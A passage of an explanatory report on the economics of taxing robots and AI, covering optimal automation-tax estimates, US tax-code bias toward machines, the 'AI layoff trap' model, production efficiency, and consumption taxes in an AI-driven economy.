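Costinot and Werning based g(z) on estimates by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who compared US local labour markets that adopted different numbers of industrial robots between 1990 and 2007. There were still only about 1.2 robots for every thousand workers in 2007, and doubling that number would have widened wage gaps by about half a per cent on average. But total US earnings were 245 times as large as spending on robots, so even a slight effect on everyone's wages was large for each dollar spent on robots.

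The most often quoted result is a robot tax of 1 to 3.7 per cent, which Dizikes (2022) reports in *Should we tax robots?*, an article for MIT News. The range comes from a 2019 draft in which Costinot and Werning varied how strongly people's work responds to pay. A weak response (0.1, meaning that a 10 per cent rise in pay leads to 1 per cent more work) gave a tax of 1 per cent, and a stronger one (0.5) gave 3.7 per cent. If people barely respond to pay, the government can redistribute through income tax alone without discouraging much work, so a robot tax adds little.

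Costinot and Werning's April 2022 draft gives higher figures, with a main estimate of 4.28 per cent and alternatives from 3.78 to 6.42 per cent. The highest assumes that people who become richer through higher pay want more free time, which cancels the extra work that the higher pay would otherwise encourage. In the formula, this sets εM to zero and raises the tax by half. Both drafts support a tax of a few per cent rather than the steep tax that some supporters have in mind. Werning told MIT News that those supporters are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

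The same method gives a tariff of only 0.07 per cent on Chinese imports. Imports had about the same effect on wage gaps as robots, but Americans spent far more on them, so each dollar of imports widened the gaps less. The best tax on AI could be low for the same reason. If spending on AI became ten times as large relative to wages as spending on robots was in 2007, and doubling that spending widened wage gaps by the same half a per cent, the best tax on AI would be about a tenth of the best tax on robots. To justify the same rate, AI would have to increase inequality much more than industrial robots did.

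This also helps explain why the best tax may fall as automation spreads. Costinot and Werning modelled a simplified economy in which better machines always increase inequality and the government favours the poor. The best tax still falls as the machines improve. Total inequality keeps rising, but each additional machine adds less to it, and the tax depends on that added amount. This is only an example, and a different economy could behave differently, but it shows that rising inequality from automation is not enough to justify raising the tax.

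All these low rates assume that the government can also set the income tax well. Costinot and Werning calculated the best machine tax in the simplified economy for a government that cannot change a flat income tax of 27 per cent. It ranges from a subsidy of 11 per cent, if the government does not care about equality, to a tax of 126 per cent, if it cares only about the poorest. When the government can choose its income tax freely, the range is zero to 5.4 per cent. A politician who thinks Congress will never raise income taxes on the rich could therefore use the model to defend a very high automation tax, though the benefits would be tiny compared with those of reforming the income tax.

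### Whether it is worth having a separate tax

Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, also concludes that most redistribution should come through the income tax. In his model, robots replace routine workers, who tend to earn less than people in non-routine cognitive jobs such as management but more than people in non-routine manual jobs such as cleaning. A robot tax that raises routine workers' wages narrows their gap with cognitive workers but may widen their gap with manual workers, so its overall effect on inequality is unclear.

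In Thuemmel's calculations, the government should subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them once they become cheaper. The timing is almost the opposite in the Guerreiro model, where the tax is highest at the start. The two models agree more closely that the gains from a robot tax are small. Thuemmel finds that a government reforming the current tax system could get most of the benefit by adjusting the income tax, and that taxing robots differently from other equipment would add almost nothing. De Ingenieur's *Tax on robots not particularly profitable* reports that, in an earlier version of Thuemmel's research, a tax of 3.5 to 4 per cent would raise purchasing power by $20 per person a year.

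A government that could tell who had gained from AI would not need to tax machines. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) considers a tax on workers whom AI makes more productive, with the money going to the workers it replaces. The rate needed to keep replaced workers at their old wage rises at first as AI improves, then falls, because the taxed workers' incomes eventually grow faster than the compensation. The taxed workers are still better off after paying. But the tax office would need to know which workers AI had helped. A fraud investigator who had gained from AI and a plumber who hadn't might both earn $120,000 a year, and an ordinary income tax would treat them the same.

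### When the machines do cognitive work

Most of this research describes machines that replace factory workers and clerks while helping professionals. But AI also does non-routine cognitive tasks, such as writing software and drafting contracts. If it lowers the pay of well-paid cognitive workers, it reduces inequality between them and manual workers, which can justify a subsidy instead of a tax.

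Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) show this in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* by adapting Slavík and Yazici's model. They divide workers into cognitive and manual, and capital into AI and traditional machinery. In their model, more machinery raises cognitive wages relative to manual wages, and more AI lowers them. They cite evidence from European regions for the effect of AI. The model assumes that workers cannot switch between cognitive and manual work.

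Suppose a programmer earns $60 an hour and a roofer earns $30. The government wants to help the roofer, but the programmer could match a full-time roofer's weekly income by working 20 hours and claim the same help. More AI might change the wages to $55 and $32. The programmer would then need to work about 23 hours, so passing as a roofer would be less attractive and the government could redistribute more. In this situation, it should subsidise AI and tax traditional machinery.

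Now suppose AI becomes so good at programming that the programmer earns $25 an hour, while the roofer earns $40. The government wants to help the programmer, but the roofer could earn the programmer's $1,000 a week in 25 hours. If more AI pushed the programmer's wage down to $20, the roofer would need only 20 hours to match the programmer's weekly income. In this case AI makes redistribution harder, so the government should tax it and subsidise machinery. A universal basic income would not change either conclusion.

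According to the paper's abstract, the turning point comes when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, but in the paper's mathematics it depends on a slightly different condition, whether manual workers would gain by passing as cognitive ones. Growiec and colleagues think the turning point could come soon, but they don't estimate when or how high the tax should be. As long as programmers and lawyers earn much more than roofers and cleaners, their model supports a subsidy for AI, which makes it hard to use in defence of a tax today.

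However, the answer depends heavily on how economists group workers. The claims handler and the fraud investigator both do cognitive work. If AI replaces the handler and helps the investigator, it widens the wage gap between them, as in the Guerreiro model, which supports a tax. The same AI could narrow the gap between programmers and roofers. A tax on all AI would affect both gaps, and economists have not yet used these models to measure which effect is larger. Evidence on how AI changes wages at each level of pay, like the evidence Costinot and Werning had for robots, would help more than another model.

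The case for making the tax temporary also weakens if AI spreads to most cognitive work. In the Guerreiro model, the tax falls to zero because young people can train for jobs that machines make more valuable. If AI could soon do those jobs as well, a 20-year-old would have no safe choice, and cutting support for the losing occupation would only punish people for bad luck. The version of the model without a choice of skills would then be the better guide, and its tax lasts much longer.

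If AI could do every essential task, narrowing wage gaps would do little to reduce inequality. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka argue in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) that most income would then go to the owners of physical capital, including computer hardware and robots. They expect that only policies that share out that income would reduce inequality for good, such as giving everyone a stake in capital or funding a basic income with capital taxes. An automation tax that works through wages therefore best suits a period when many people still compete with machines for work.

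### What this means for a levy on developers

In both the Guerreiro model and the Costinot and Werning model, the tax falls on the use of robots, and robot makers earn no profit because competition drives the price of a robot down to its cost. The models therefore cannot be used to determine whether OpenAI or Anthropic owes anything for its gains, which is the question behind Casar's argument that the winners should pay.

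A levy on AI sales could still work like an automation tax if developers raised their prices by the full amount. Casar's 3 per cent rate is close to some of the estimates for robots. But if a developer absorbed the levy, the insurer would pay the same price for its AI, have the same reason to dismiss its claims handlers, and pay the remaining ones no more. On this view, the policy helps workers by making AI more expensive, which someone who wants developers to pay out of their own profits would see as a failure. A levy on developers would also miss older kinds of automation, such as warehouse robots and self-service tills, which would be taxed in these models if they replaced routine workers.

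In their 2019 draft, Costinot and Werning also considered whether governments should discourage the invention of machines that increase inequality. They concluded that inequality is no reason to do so if the government can tax the machines' use. For AI, this would favour taxing the use of AI services over taxing developers' research or training of new models.

Such a tax would raise little money. Earnings were 245 times as large as spending on robots, so a 4.28 per cent robot tax would have raised about $10 a year for every worker earning $60,000. A tax on AI would bring in more if spending on AI exceeded spending on robots. These economists chose their rates to adjust wages, not to raise a particular sum, so a fund for retraining or income support would need a rate based on its own costs.

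The effect on wages may also be too small to save a particular job. The insurer's $600,000 subscription replaces 20 people who each work about 2,000 hours a year, so the AI costs $15 for each hour of work it replaces. A 5.1 per cent tax would add 77 cents, but the handlers cost more than $30 an hour, so the insurer would still dismiss them. In the simplest version of the Guerreiro model, wages would fall until people and machines cost the same, and the tax would then raise the handlers' pay from $15 to $15.77.

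In the Guerreiro model, nobody is laid off; routine workers keep working for lower pay or choose to work fewer hours. The Costinot and Werning formula likewise includes job losses only through their effect on wages. A claims handler who has just been dismissed gains nothing from a higher wage for claims handlers until another firm offers them a job.

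## The case that firms automate too much

The wage models treat an automation tax as a way to reduce inequality. Other economists argue that firms automate more than is good for the economy, which would justify a tax even if the government did not care about inequality. They give three reasons: US taxes favour machines over people, displaced workers cannot borrow enough to live on while they change careers, and job cuts reduce spending by firms' customers.

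### A tax code that favours machines

Suppose a firm can pay a worker $100 to do a task or buy software that does it for $98. The firm buys the software and saves $2. But if $25 of the worker's pay goes to tax, the firm could have employed the same person for $75 without the tax. The switch wastes resources because $98 of software replaces work that someone would have done for $75.

To measure this bias, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the effective tax on labour is 25.5 per cent of what an employer spends on a worker. This figure combines the 15.3 per cent payroll tax with an average income tax of about 10 per cent for people outside the top 5 per cent of earners. It also allows for benefits such as health insurance, which workers value at only about 65 cents for each dollar they cost. Including the public benefits that people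 give up when they take a job raises the rate to 33.5 per cent.

The effective tax rate on capital is the share of an investment's return that goes to tax. If a machine must earn 5 per cent for investors to keep 4 per cent, the rate is 20 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues combined the taxes on company profits, dividends, capital gains and interest, then subtracted the value of deductions for equipment and borrowing. By their estimate, the rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 per cent in 2000 to 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax cuts.

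Much of the fall came from letting companies deduct the price of equipment sooner. A company that buys a $100 machine and deducts the full price at once saves $21 in corporate tax, so the machine costs it $79 after tax. If the machine brings in $110 a year later and is then worthless, the company pays 21 per cent of that in tax and keeps $86.90, a 10 per cent return on its $79. It would earn the same return with no corporate tax. If it had to wait a year to deduct the price, it would pay $2.10 in tax on its $10 profit and earn only 7.9 per cent.

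The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the main US tax law of 2025, made the immediate deduction permanent for most equipment and software. Without it, companies could have deducted only 40 per cent of the price immediately in 2025, with no extra first-year deduction from 2027. The law also restored immediate deductions for research, including software that firms write for themselves. The table gives estimates for corporate investment from the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), where a negative rate means a subsidy.

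| Investment | Before the 2025 law | After the law | After the law, if the company borrows the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% | −21.2% |
| Off-the-shelf software | 20.2% | 1.8% | −23.3% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% | −23.3% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% | −146.4% |
| Commercial and health-care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% | 2.8% |

The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) explains that the immediate deduction cuts the company's own tax on software to zero. The remaining 1.8 per cent reflects investors' taxes and the deduction for interest. Borrowing produces a subsidy because companies deduct the interest they pay, while many lenders owe little or no tax on it.

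The Congressional Research Service, using its own method, finds the same trend as Acemoglu and colleagues. It puts the tax rate on corporate investment as a whole at 15.4 per cent before the 2017 law, 8.7 per cent just after it, and about 7 per cent now. These figures do not continue the series from Acemoglu and colleagues, who used the tax that companies actually paid instead of the statutory rate.

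An employer that rents AI benefits only indirectly from the low tax rate on equipment. The cloud operator that owns the servers gets that rate, and the employer benefits if competition forces the operator to lower its prices. AI developers' research gets the largest subsidy, although a developer without taxable profit has to wait to use it.

### What better tax rates would do

A government raising a given sum does the least damage by putting higher taxes on whatever responds least to them. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that labour and capital respond about equally. For each 1 per cent rise in after-tax pay, people work 0.7 per cent more, and for each 1 per cent rise in the after-tax return, they supply 0.65 per cent more capital. That alone would justify similar tax rates. But studies of displaced workers typically find lasting earnings losses of 5 to 25 per cent, which suggests that jobs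 are worth more to workers than their alternatives and that the economy has too few jobs even without taxes. The best tax rate is therefore lower on labour, at 18.22 per cent, than on capital, at 26.65 per cent.

By the model's estimate, moving from the tax rates of the 2010s to these rates would raise employment by 4.02 per cent and leave total revenue unchanged. Firms would automate 4.1 per cent fewer tasks. Longer hours count as employment in the model, so part of the increase would not be new jobs. The gain in welfare is much smaller, equivalent to 0.38 per cent more consumption, or $190 a year for someone who spends $50,000.

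If Congress set both taxes at the best rates, an automation tax would add nothing, because firms would already face the right prices. The tax helps when Congress cannot or will not set those rates. With the tax rates of the 2010s, the best automation tax is 10.15 per cent, so firms would automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15 per cent. Employment would rise by 1.14 per cent and output would fall by only 0.1 per cent, because the tax would stop only the automation that saves firms little. Like the lower taxes in the wage models, it would not save the claims handlers' jobs.

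This tax is narrower than a levy on all AI sales because it applies only to machines that do tasks at which people still have a relative advantage. In one version, the government combines it with a lower tax on other machines. Acemoglu and colleagues want firms to use machines fully in work that machines clearly do better, since cheaper output there raises demand for workers elsewhere.

Cutting the payroll tax is simpler. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost the government $162,851 per job created, and that a payroll tax cut with the same total cost would have cost $45,954 per job. Acemoglu told Brookings, in *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), that correcting the tax system has the advantage of leaving decisions about automation to private firms.

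### How critics answer the tax argument

The best tax on capital depends heavily on how readily people supply it. In comments published with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick cited estimates that a 1 per cent rise in the return increases the supply by 6 to 14 per cent, around ten to twenty times the figure in the model. Robert Hall suggested that if capital responded without limit, the best tax on it would be about 10 per cent, which would make the rates of the 2010s about right. Acemoglu replied that the evidence doesn't support an unlimited response, and Restrepo said the gains in employment and welfare remained when the model assumed a stronger response. Hall's figure is well above the Congressional Research Service's figures for current rates on equipment and software, though the comparison is rough because the methods differ.

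A harder problem is the lack of direct evidence that tax differences cause automation. Olivier Blanchard raised this when the economists presented the paper, and suggested comparing countries and industries with different tax rates. The studies of immediate deductions that Zwick cited found that employment stayed the same or rose as companies bought more equipment. One found that skilled employment rose while unskilled employment fell. Lower taxes on equipment may therefore hurt some workers without reducing total employment.

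Two Washington research groups, the Tax Foundation and ITIF, criticised a later policy brief in which the same economists recommended higher taxes on equipment and software. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, by Watson, cites a study of 17 countries in which robots raised wages and productivity without reducing total hours worked. ITIF's *How MIT’s “Work of the Future” Project Gets It Wrong* (2020) relies on the same study. The study covers industrial robots from 1993 to 2007, so it provides little evidence about AI, and Watson acknowledges that it found some harm to low-skilled workers.

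ITIF, a technology policy think tank, also accuses the economists of the "lump of labor" fallacy, the mistake of assuming that there is a fixed amount of work to do. It argues that when machines made food cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, which created jobs for former farm workers. But the economists' model does not assume this. Cheaper production can create jobs in the model, though too few when the savings are small. If software does a $100 task for $98, customers gain at most $2 to spend elsewhere.

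ITIF's point about payroll taxes is stronger. If employers pass these taxes on to workers through lower pay, labour costs the same as it would without them, so the taxes give firms no reason to automate. This would be true if people worked the same amount whatever they earned. But if lower pay leads some people to work less, employers have to offer more to fill their jobs, and part of the tax raises the cost of labour. How much the tax encourages automation therefore depends on how much less people work when their pay falls.

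Watson argues that an immediate deduction treats machines the same as wages. That is correct for the corporate income tax, but workers still owe payroll and income tax on their wages. ITIF goes further and says the tax system should favour machinery, because other firms learn from a company that invests in new equipment. If this benefit is large enough, today's low rates could be right. James Poterba, another economist who commented on the paper, thought such benefits were worth considering but could not quantify them.

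Even economists who accept that the bias exists may doubt that an automation tax could correct it. Lawrence Katz pointed out that a tax authority would have to work out which investments replace workers and which help them, even within a single category such as software. He also cited French evidence that automation increased employment in industries facing foreign competition. Zwick expected companies to relabel their equipment. Consultants in the United States already specialise in reclassifying parts of buildings as short-lived equipment to get tax deductions sooner.

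### Workers who cannot borrow

A claims handler who loses a $60,000 job might need two years of training to get another that pays as well. If the handler lives on $25,000 a year in the meantime, retraining costs $70,000 in lost income. With a loan against future pay, the handler could spread that loss over 20 years by spending about $3,500 a year less, plus interest. But few banks would lend to an unemployed person on those terms, so the handler has to cut spending by $35,000 a year immediately or give up the training and take the first job available.

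Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi argue in *Inefficient Automation* (2025) that firms automate too much because they ignore this hardship. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas explain in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) that the problem would arise even with only one firm, since it comes from the labour market and not from competition. The insurer compares its wage bill with the price of software, without considering how hard it will be for the handlers to pay their rent. A tax that slowed automation would spread the job losses over more years, so more of the jobs could be cut as workers retire or choose to leave.

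This reason for a tax lasts only while displaced workers are moving into new jobs. If AI displaced one group of workers once, the tax could end when they had settled, but the reason for it would persist if improving models kept displacing new groups.

The argument weakens if the government can help workers directly. If a public fund gave each retraining handler $35,000 a year, none would need to borrow, and this reason for slowing automation would mostly disappear. A levy that paid for good adjustment assistance would therefore weaken the borrowing argument for also using the levy to discourage automation. The case for slowing automation is stronger where help arrives late or misses many of the people who need it.

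### Customers who lose their pay

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas start from the fact that workers are also customers. When a firm replaces a worker, it keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending reduces sales at every firm in the industry. They model an industry of N identical firms that split sales equally. Each firm decides what fraction of its jobs to automate.

Let w be the wage and λ the share of workers' income that they spend on the industry's products. Let η be the share of lost wages that new jobs or public benefits replace. Each automated job then reduces the industry's sales by:

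ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firm that automates the job bears only its own share of this loss, ℓ/N. If s is the saving in wages after paying for the AI, the firm compares s with ℓ/N. A group of firms trying to maximise their combined profit would compare s with the full loss, ℓ. A tax makes the firm's choice match the group's if it charges for the part of the loss that falls on rivals:

tax per automated job = ℓ − ℓ/N = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

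Suppose workers earn $60,000 a year, spend half their income in the industry (λ = 0.5), and recover 30 per cent of any pay they lose (η = 0.3). Each automated job then costs the industry 0.5 × 0.7 × $60,000 = $21,000 a year in sales. With five firms, the one that automates loses $4,200 and its rivals lose $16,800, so the tax is $16,800. With very many firms, each ignores almost the whole loss, so the tax approaches $21,000. The table shows how the tax changes when workers recover more of their pay.

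| Number of firms | 30% of lost pay replaced | 60% replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Five | $16,800 | $9,600 | $0 |
| Very many | $21,000 | $12,000 | $0 |

These are large taxes. The insurer pays $30,000 a year for the AI that replaces each claims handler, so a charge of $16,800 would be 56 per cent of that price. Casar's 3 per cent levy would be $900.

Assume that automating a job saves $30,000, and that the yearly cost of fitting AI into the firm's work rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $40,000 for the hardest. Without the tax, each of the five firms would automate until this cost reached $25,800, which is the saving minus its own lost sales. It would replace 64.5 per cent of its workers, but the firms' combined profit would be highest if they stopped at 22.5 per cent. At 64.5 per cent, each firm earns about $2,500 less for each original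 job than if none of them had automated.

The firms cannot easily solve this by agreeing to automate less. Whatever its rivals do, each firm earns more by automating up to 64.5 per cent, so it would gain by breaking the agreement. A proportional tax on profit does not help either, because the level of automation that earns a firm the most before tax also earns it the most after. A universal basic income leaves the incentive to automate unchanged, because it raises every firm's sales by the same amount however many people the firm dismisses. In this model, only a charge for each automated job closes the gap completely, although retraining and wage insurance narrow it by raising η.

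### Whether the lost spending is really lost

The result depends on where owners spend the saved wages. In the basic model, they spend none of their extra profit in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider a version in which they spend some of it there. With the figures above, and if fitting in the AI cost nothing, automation would stop reducing the industry's sales if owners spent at least 70 per cent of their profit there ($21,000 divided by $30,000). When fitting in the AI does cost something, owners' spending narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If they spent half their profit in the industry, each of the five firms would act as though it bore a third of the lost sales instead of a fifth.

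Seventy per cent is implausible for one industry, since the workers themselves spend only half their income there. But money that leaves one industry usually goes to another. Owners may spend their profit on holidays or invest it in new buildings, and the AI developer spends much of the insurer's subscription on computing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the problem would be bigger in a model with several industries, because a displaced worker buys less from all of them. However, such a model would also have to count the extra purchases that owners and AI suppliers make across those industries. Total spending falls only if the people who gain spend or invest less of the money than the workers would have. A central bank can respond to a general fall by cutting interest rates.

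The basic model also holds wages constant. If automation pushed the wage down to $45,000 while AI still cost $30,000 a job, a firm would save only $15,000 per job by automating. The five firms would automate less but still too much, and the tax would fall to $12,600. They would stop automating only if the wage fell to about $32,300. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't consider that a solution, because workers would keep their jobs but earn barely more than the AI costs.

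A more serious weakness is that the model counts workers' wages and owners' profits in dollars but leaves out what customers gain from lower prices. Firms in the basic model produce the same amount after automating as before, so when the industry's sales revenue falls, its prices fall too, and customers get the same goods for less money. Some of what the model treats as a loss to firms is therefore a gain to their customers, and a tax of $16,800 would be too high. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge, when they discuss more productive AI, that their measure understates what people can buy.

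The answer also depends on what happens to displaced workers. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that people displaced by AI are unlikely to leave the labour market for good. If they soon found jobs that paid as well, η would be 1 and the tax would be zero. If the new jobs paid better, firms would automate too little and the government should subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this less likely, because displaced workers in the past suffered large, lasting earnings losses.

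They say their theory would gain support if mass layoffs coincided with falling profits in competitive industries, since cheaper technology normally raises profits. They add that AI has not yet displaced enough workers to test this. For now, the model shows a possible danger but is weak evidence for any particular tax rate.

### Charging the employer or the developer

All three arguments concern an employer's decision to replace a worker. To correct that decision, a tax has to raise the cost of automation but not of other uses of AI. A tax on AI developers does this badly because it applies to all uses alike.

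A layoff tax is better targeted, because the employer pays when it dismisses someone. US states already have a mild version, since they charge employers a higher rate for unemployment insurance when more of their former workers claim benefits. But states cap the rate, so a firm at the maximum pays nothing extra for its next dismissal. In *The Joint Design of Unemployment Insurance and Employment Protection* (2008), Blanchard and Jean Tirole start from a simple case in which the employer pays a tax equal to the benefits its dismissed workers receive.

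Under Senator Kelly's plan, each of the 20 claims handlers would receive at least $22,500. If the insurer had to cover that minimum, it would pay $450,000, whereas a 3 per cent levy on its subscription would collect $18,000 a year. The insurer would still gain by automating, since it saves about $690,000 a year. The government would not have to prove that AI caused the dismissals, because unemployment benefits cost the same whatever the cause.

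Employers could avoid a layoff tax by not replacing people who leave, or by using contractors. The tax would also make firms more cautious about hiring, since they might later be taxed for laying off the people they hire. A firm that lays people off because it is failing may be unable to pay. A new insurer that used AI from the start would owe nothing, even if it took customers from an older rival and forced that rival to cut jobs. Katz considered linking a company's tax on capital to whether it maintained its workforce, but warned that too many other things affect employment.

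Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose charging the employer for each automated task, using payroll records, purchasing records and compulsory reports. The charge could apply to a new insurer that uses AI instead of hiring staff, if officials could say how many people it would have employed without AI. But officials would have to guess that number, and companies would dispute their guesses.

Taxes further up the supply chain avoid these disputes. One example is a compute tax, which falls on the chips or computing time used for AI. The Cato Institute (2026) quotes Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, calling it "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". Computing use would be easier to measure than automated jobs, but taxing it would also raise the cost of AI that helps workers. If developers found ways to do the same work with less computing, the tax on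 each automated job would shrink just as automation became cheaper.

Acemoglu and colleagues do give one reason for policy to target developers. Inventors capture only part of the value of their technology, so they may not develop the kinds that would benefit society most. If tax breaks have already steered research towards replacing workers, correcting the tax rates may not be enough to redirect it. In that case, they suggest subsidising technology that creates new tasks for people and temporarily discouraging research into further automation. A flat tax on AI revenue would do neither, and taxing AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them at different rates would be hard, since the same general model can do both.

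## The case for general taxes instead of an AI tax

The proposals so far treat AI as a special case. Many economists and tax specialists think AI doesn't need its own tax. Some want to fund help for displaced workers through general taxes on income, profit or spending. Others oppose any new tax on productive technology, whatever the money would pay for.

The Tax Foundation is in the second group. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu asks readers to imagine a tax designed to slow railways in the late nineteenth century, or inventory software in the 1980s. The paper also cites Japan's slow adoption of software as one cause of the country's stagnation since 1990. These examples suggest that falling behind on technology harms an economy over decades, but they don't show that a tax of 2 or 3 per cent would make a country fall behind. The stronger argument against taxing businesses'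 tools comes from economic theory.

### Why economists leave business inputs untaxed

Suppose an insurer can process a claim with $10 worth of AI or $10.50 worth of older software. A 10 per cent tax on AI raises its cost to $11, so the insurer uses the older software. Processing each claim now uses 50 cents more in resources, and the government collects nothing from the AI tax. A tax on insurance premiums would raise money without affecting the choice of software.

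In 1971, Diamond and Mirrlees, in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*, proved a general version of this, the production efficiency theorem. Their argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the tax system leads firms to use wasteful methods. The economy could then produce a little more of some goods without producing less of any others.
2. The government could pass the extra output on to consumers, for example by paying every household a slightly larger flat sum.
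3. Households would be better off, so the original taxes were not the best available.
4. The best taxes therefore leave firms using the least wasteful methods. Taxes on sales between firms push them away from those methods, so the best system has none.

The theorem holds even if the government cares a great deal about equality, because it can redistribute by taxing what people earn and buy. In a competitive industry with no excess profit, a tax on the AI that firms use ends up in consumer prices. The government could tax the goods directly and collect the same revenue without the waste.

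The theorem's conditions may not hold for AI, however. Diamond and Mirrlees assume that firms earn no pure profit, or that the government takes all of it. If a developer earns large profits that other taxes miss, taxing its sales to businesses might be worth some waste. The theorem also assumes that the government can tax every good and every kind of work at a separate rate. No income tax has separate rates for claims handlers and fraud investigators, which is why the wage models can justify a small automation tax. Finally, the theorem assumes that all other tax rates are already optimal, and Acemoglu and colleagues argue that US taxes on labour and capital are not.

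### The same product taxed three times

A tax on business inputs can also build up along a chain of suppliers. Suppose a developer sells a software firm $100 worth of access to its model. The firm adds $100 worth of work and sells an AI tool to an advice company, which adds another $100 worth of work and sells AI tax advice to households. The government charges a token tax of 10 per cent of the price whenever a company sells an AI service, and each company passes on the full cost.

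| Seller | AI bought from supplier | Own work | Tax | Price to the next buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $0 | $100 | $10.00 | $110.00 |
| Software firm | $110 | $100 | $21.00 | $231.00 |
| Advice company | $231 | $100 | $33.10 | $364.10 |

The government collects $64.10 on $300 worth of work, an effective rate of 21.4 per cent. If it taxed only the sale to households, it would collect $30 and the advice would cost $330. It could still raise $64.10 by charging households 21.4 per cent, and they would still pay $364.10. But the software firm would no longer have a reason to replace $100 worth of AI with something worse that cost $109. The three companies would also lose a tax reason to merge, because a merged company would owe only $30 under the tax on every sale.

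A 3 per cent tax on every sale would raise $18.36 instead of $9. Casar's bill covers companies that sell access to models as well as those that develop them, so it could increase the total tax in this way unless resellers received credit for tax already paid.

A value-added tax, or VAT, gives that credit. Each company charges tax on its sales and subtracts the tax it paid on its purchases. At 10 per cent, each of the three companies would send the government $10, for a total of $30. About 170 countries have a VAT, according to Bloomberg Government, but the United States does not.

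A tax only on final use would raise money with less waste than a tax on business use, but it would exempt companies that use AI to replace workers. TaxProf Blog quotes an explanation in which somebody who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter would pay the tax, but somebody who uses it to build an advertising campaign would not. The insurer would owe nothing on the $600,000 subscription that replaced 20 claims handlers. Tom Steyer's campaign wanted the opposite, telling Bloomberg that his token tax would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers".

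### Redistributing through the income tax

Someone who accepts that businesses should buy AI tax-free might still want a special tax on the AI that households buy, perhaps because well-paid people buy the most expensive subscriptions. Atkinson and Stiglitz's 1976 paper *The Design of Tax Structure* shows when such taxes are a mistake.

Austaxpolicy, an Australian tax policy site, explains their result with a tax on Rolls-Royces. Like an income tax, the tax discourages high earners from working because it reduces what their income can buy, but it also pushes them towards other cars. A higher income tax on the same people would raise the money without affecting which car they buy. The government should therefore tax all goods at the same rate and redistribute through the income tax. The same reasoning applies to a $200-a-month AI subscription. Corrective taxes, such as those on pollution, are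 an exception and can be added to the common rate.

The result requires that people differ only in how much they can earn, and that their choice between goods does not depend on how much free time they have. Stiglitz wrote in *Pareto efficient taxation and expenditures* (2018) that he and Atkinson never found the second condition plausible, since somebody with no free time has little use for skis. An AI game is also of little use without free time, so a government might have reason to tax it slightly more than an AI tool that fills in forms.

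The first condition matters more. Cremer, Pestieau and Rochet (2001) proved in *Direct versus indirect taxation* that taxing goods at different rates can still be useful when people also differ in what they own. Critics of capital taxes have used the 1976 result to argue against taxing interest, by treating next year's spending as a separate good from this year's. Stiglitz calls this a misreading and argues that the large differences in inherited wealth could justify a high tax on income from capital.

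He also finds that both the 1976 result and production efficiency can fail if taxes change the wages of low-skilled workers relative to high-skilled ones. If AI shifts income from wages to shareholders, or keeps changing relative wages, both theories become weaker guides to policy.

### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

Korinek and Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia, ask in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) which taxes would work if machines could do almost all valuable work. In a policy summary, *The future of tax policy* (2026), they disclose that Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and say that the company had no input into their analysis.

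In the first stage, people earn a shrinking share of national income from work but still do most of the consuming. A tax on wages then raises little at any rate. In their model, the most it can raise, as a share of output, is:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly people's work responds to their after-tax pay. If ε is 0.5, a wage tax can raise at most 50 per cent of output when capital's share is one-third, but only 9.5 per cent when capital's share is 90 per cent. US taxes take about 25 per cent of GDP.

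Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes at this stage. A consumption tax applies to any money people spend, whether it comes from wages, profits or old savings, and it doesn't reduce the return on saving. With a 25 per cent consumption tax, $100 buys $80 worth of goods today. If someone saves the $100 for a year at 5 per cent interest, they have $105, which buys $84 worth, still 5 per cent more. With a 40 per cent tax on interest instead, they would have $103, a return of only 3 per cent. People would probably save less, leaving less money to build factories and data centres.

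A consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 per cent to replace all current US taxes. Displaced workers living on their savings would pay it too, so Korinek and Lockwood combine it with an equal payment to everyone. For example, with a 25 per cent tax and a $5,000 payment, a displaced worker who spent $25,000 a year, including the tax, would pay $5,000 in tax and break even. Somebody who spent $250,000 would pay $50,000 in tax and receive the same $5,000.

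The table shows the recommended use for each of the main AI taxes. A token tax on final use is a kind of consumption tax, while a compute tax on hardware discourages investment and has been compared to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

| Tax | What it falls on | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | AI output | First stage, final use only |
| Digital services tax | Consumer services, such as AI assistants | First stage, final use only |
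| Robot services tax | Services such as robotic home cleaning | First stage, final use only |
| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Mainly second stage |
| Compute tax | Chips and data centres | Mainly second stage |

In the second stage, AI systems run most of the economy and use most of their output to expand. They pay few wages and sell little to people, so taxes on wages and consumption miss most of the economy. The government would then have to tax the AI systems' capital. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting from a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow.

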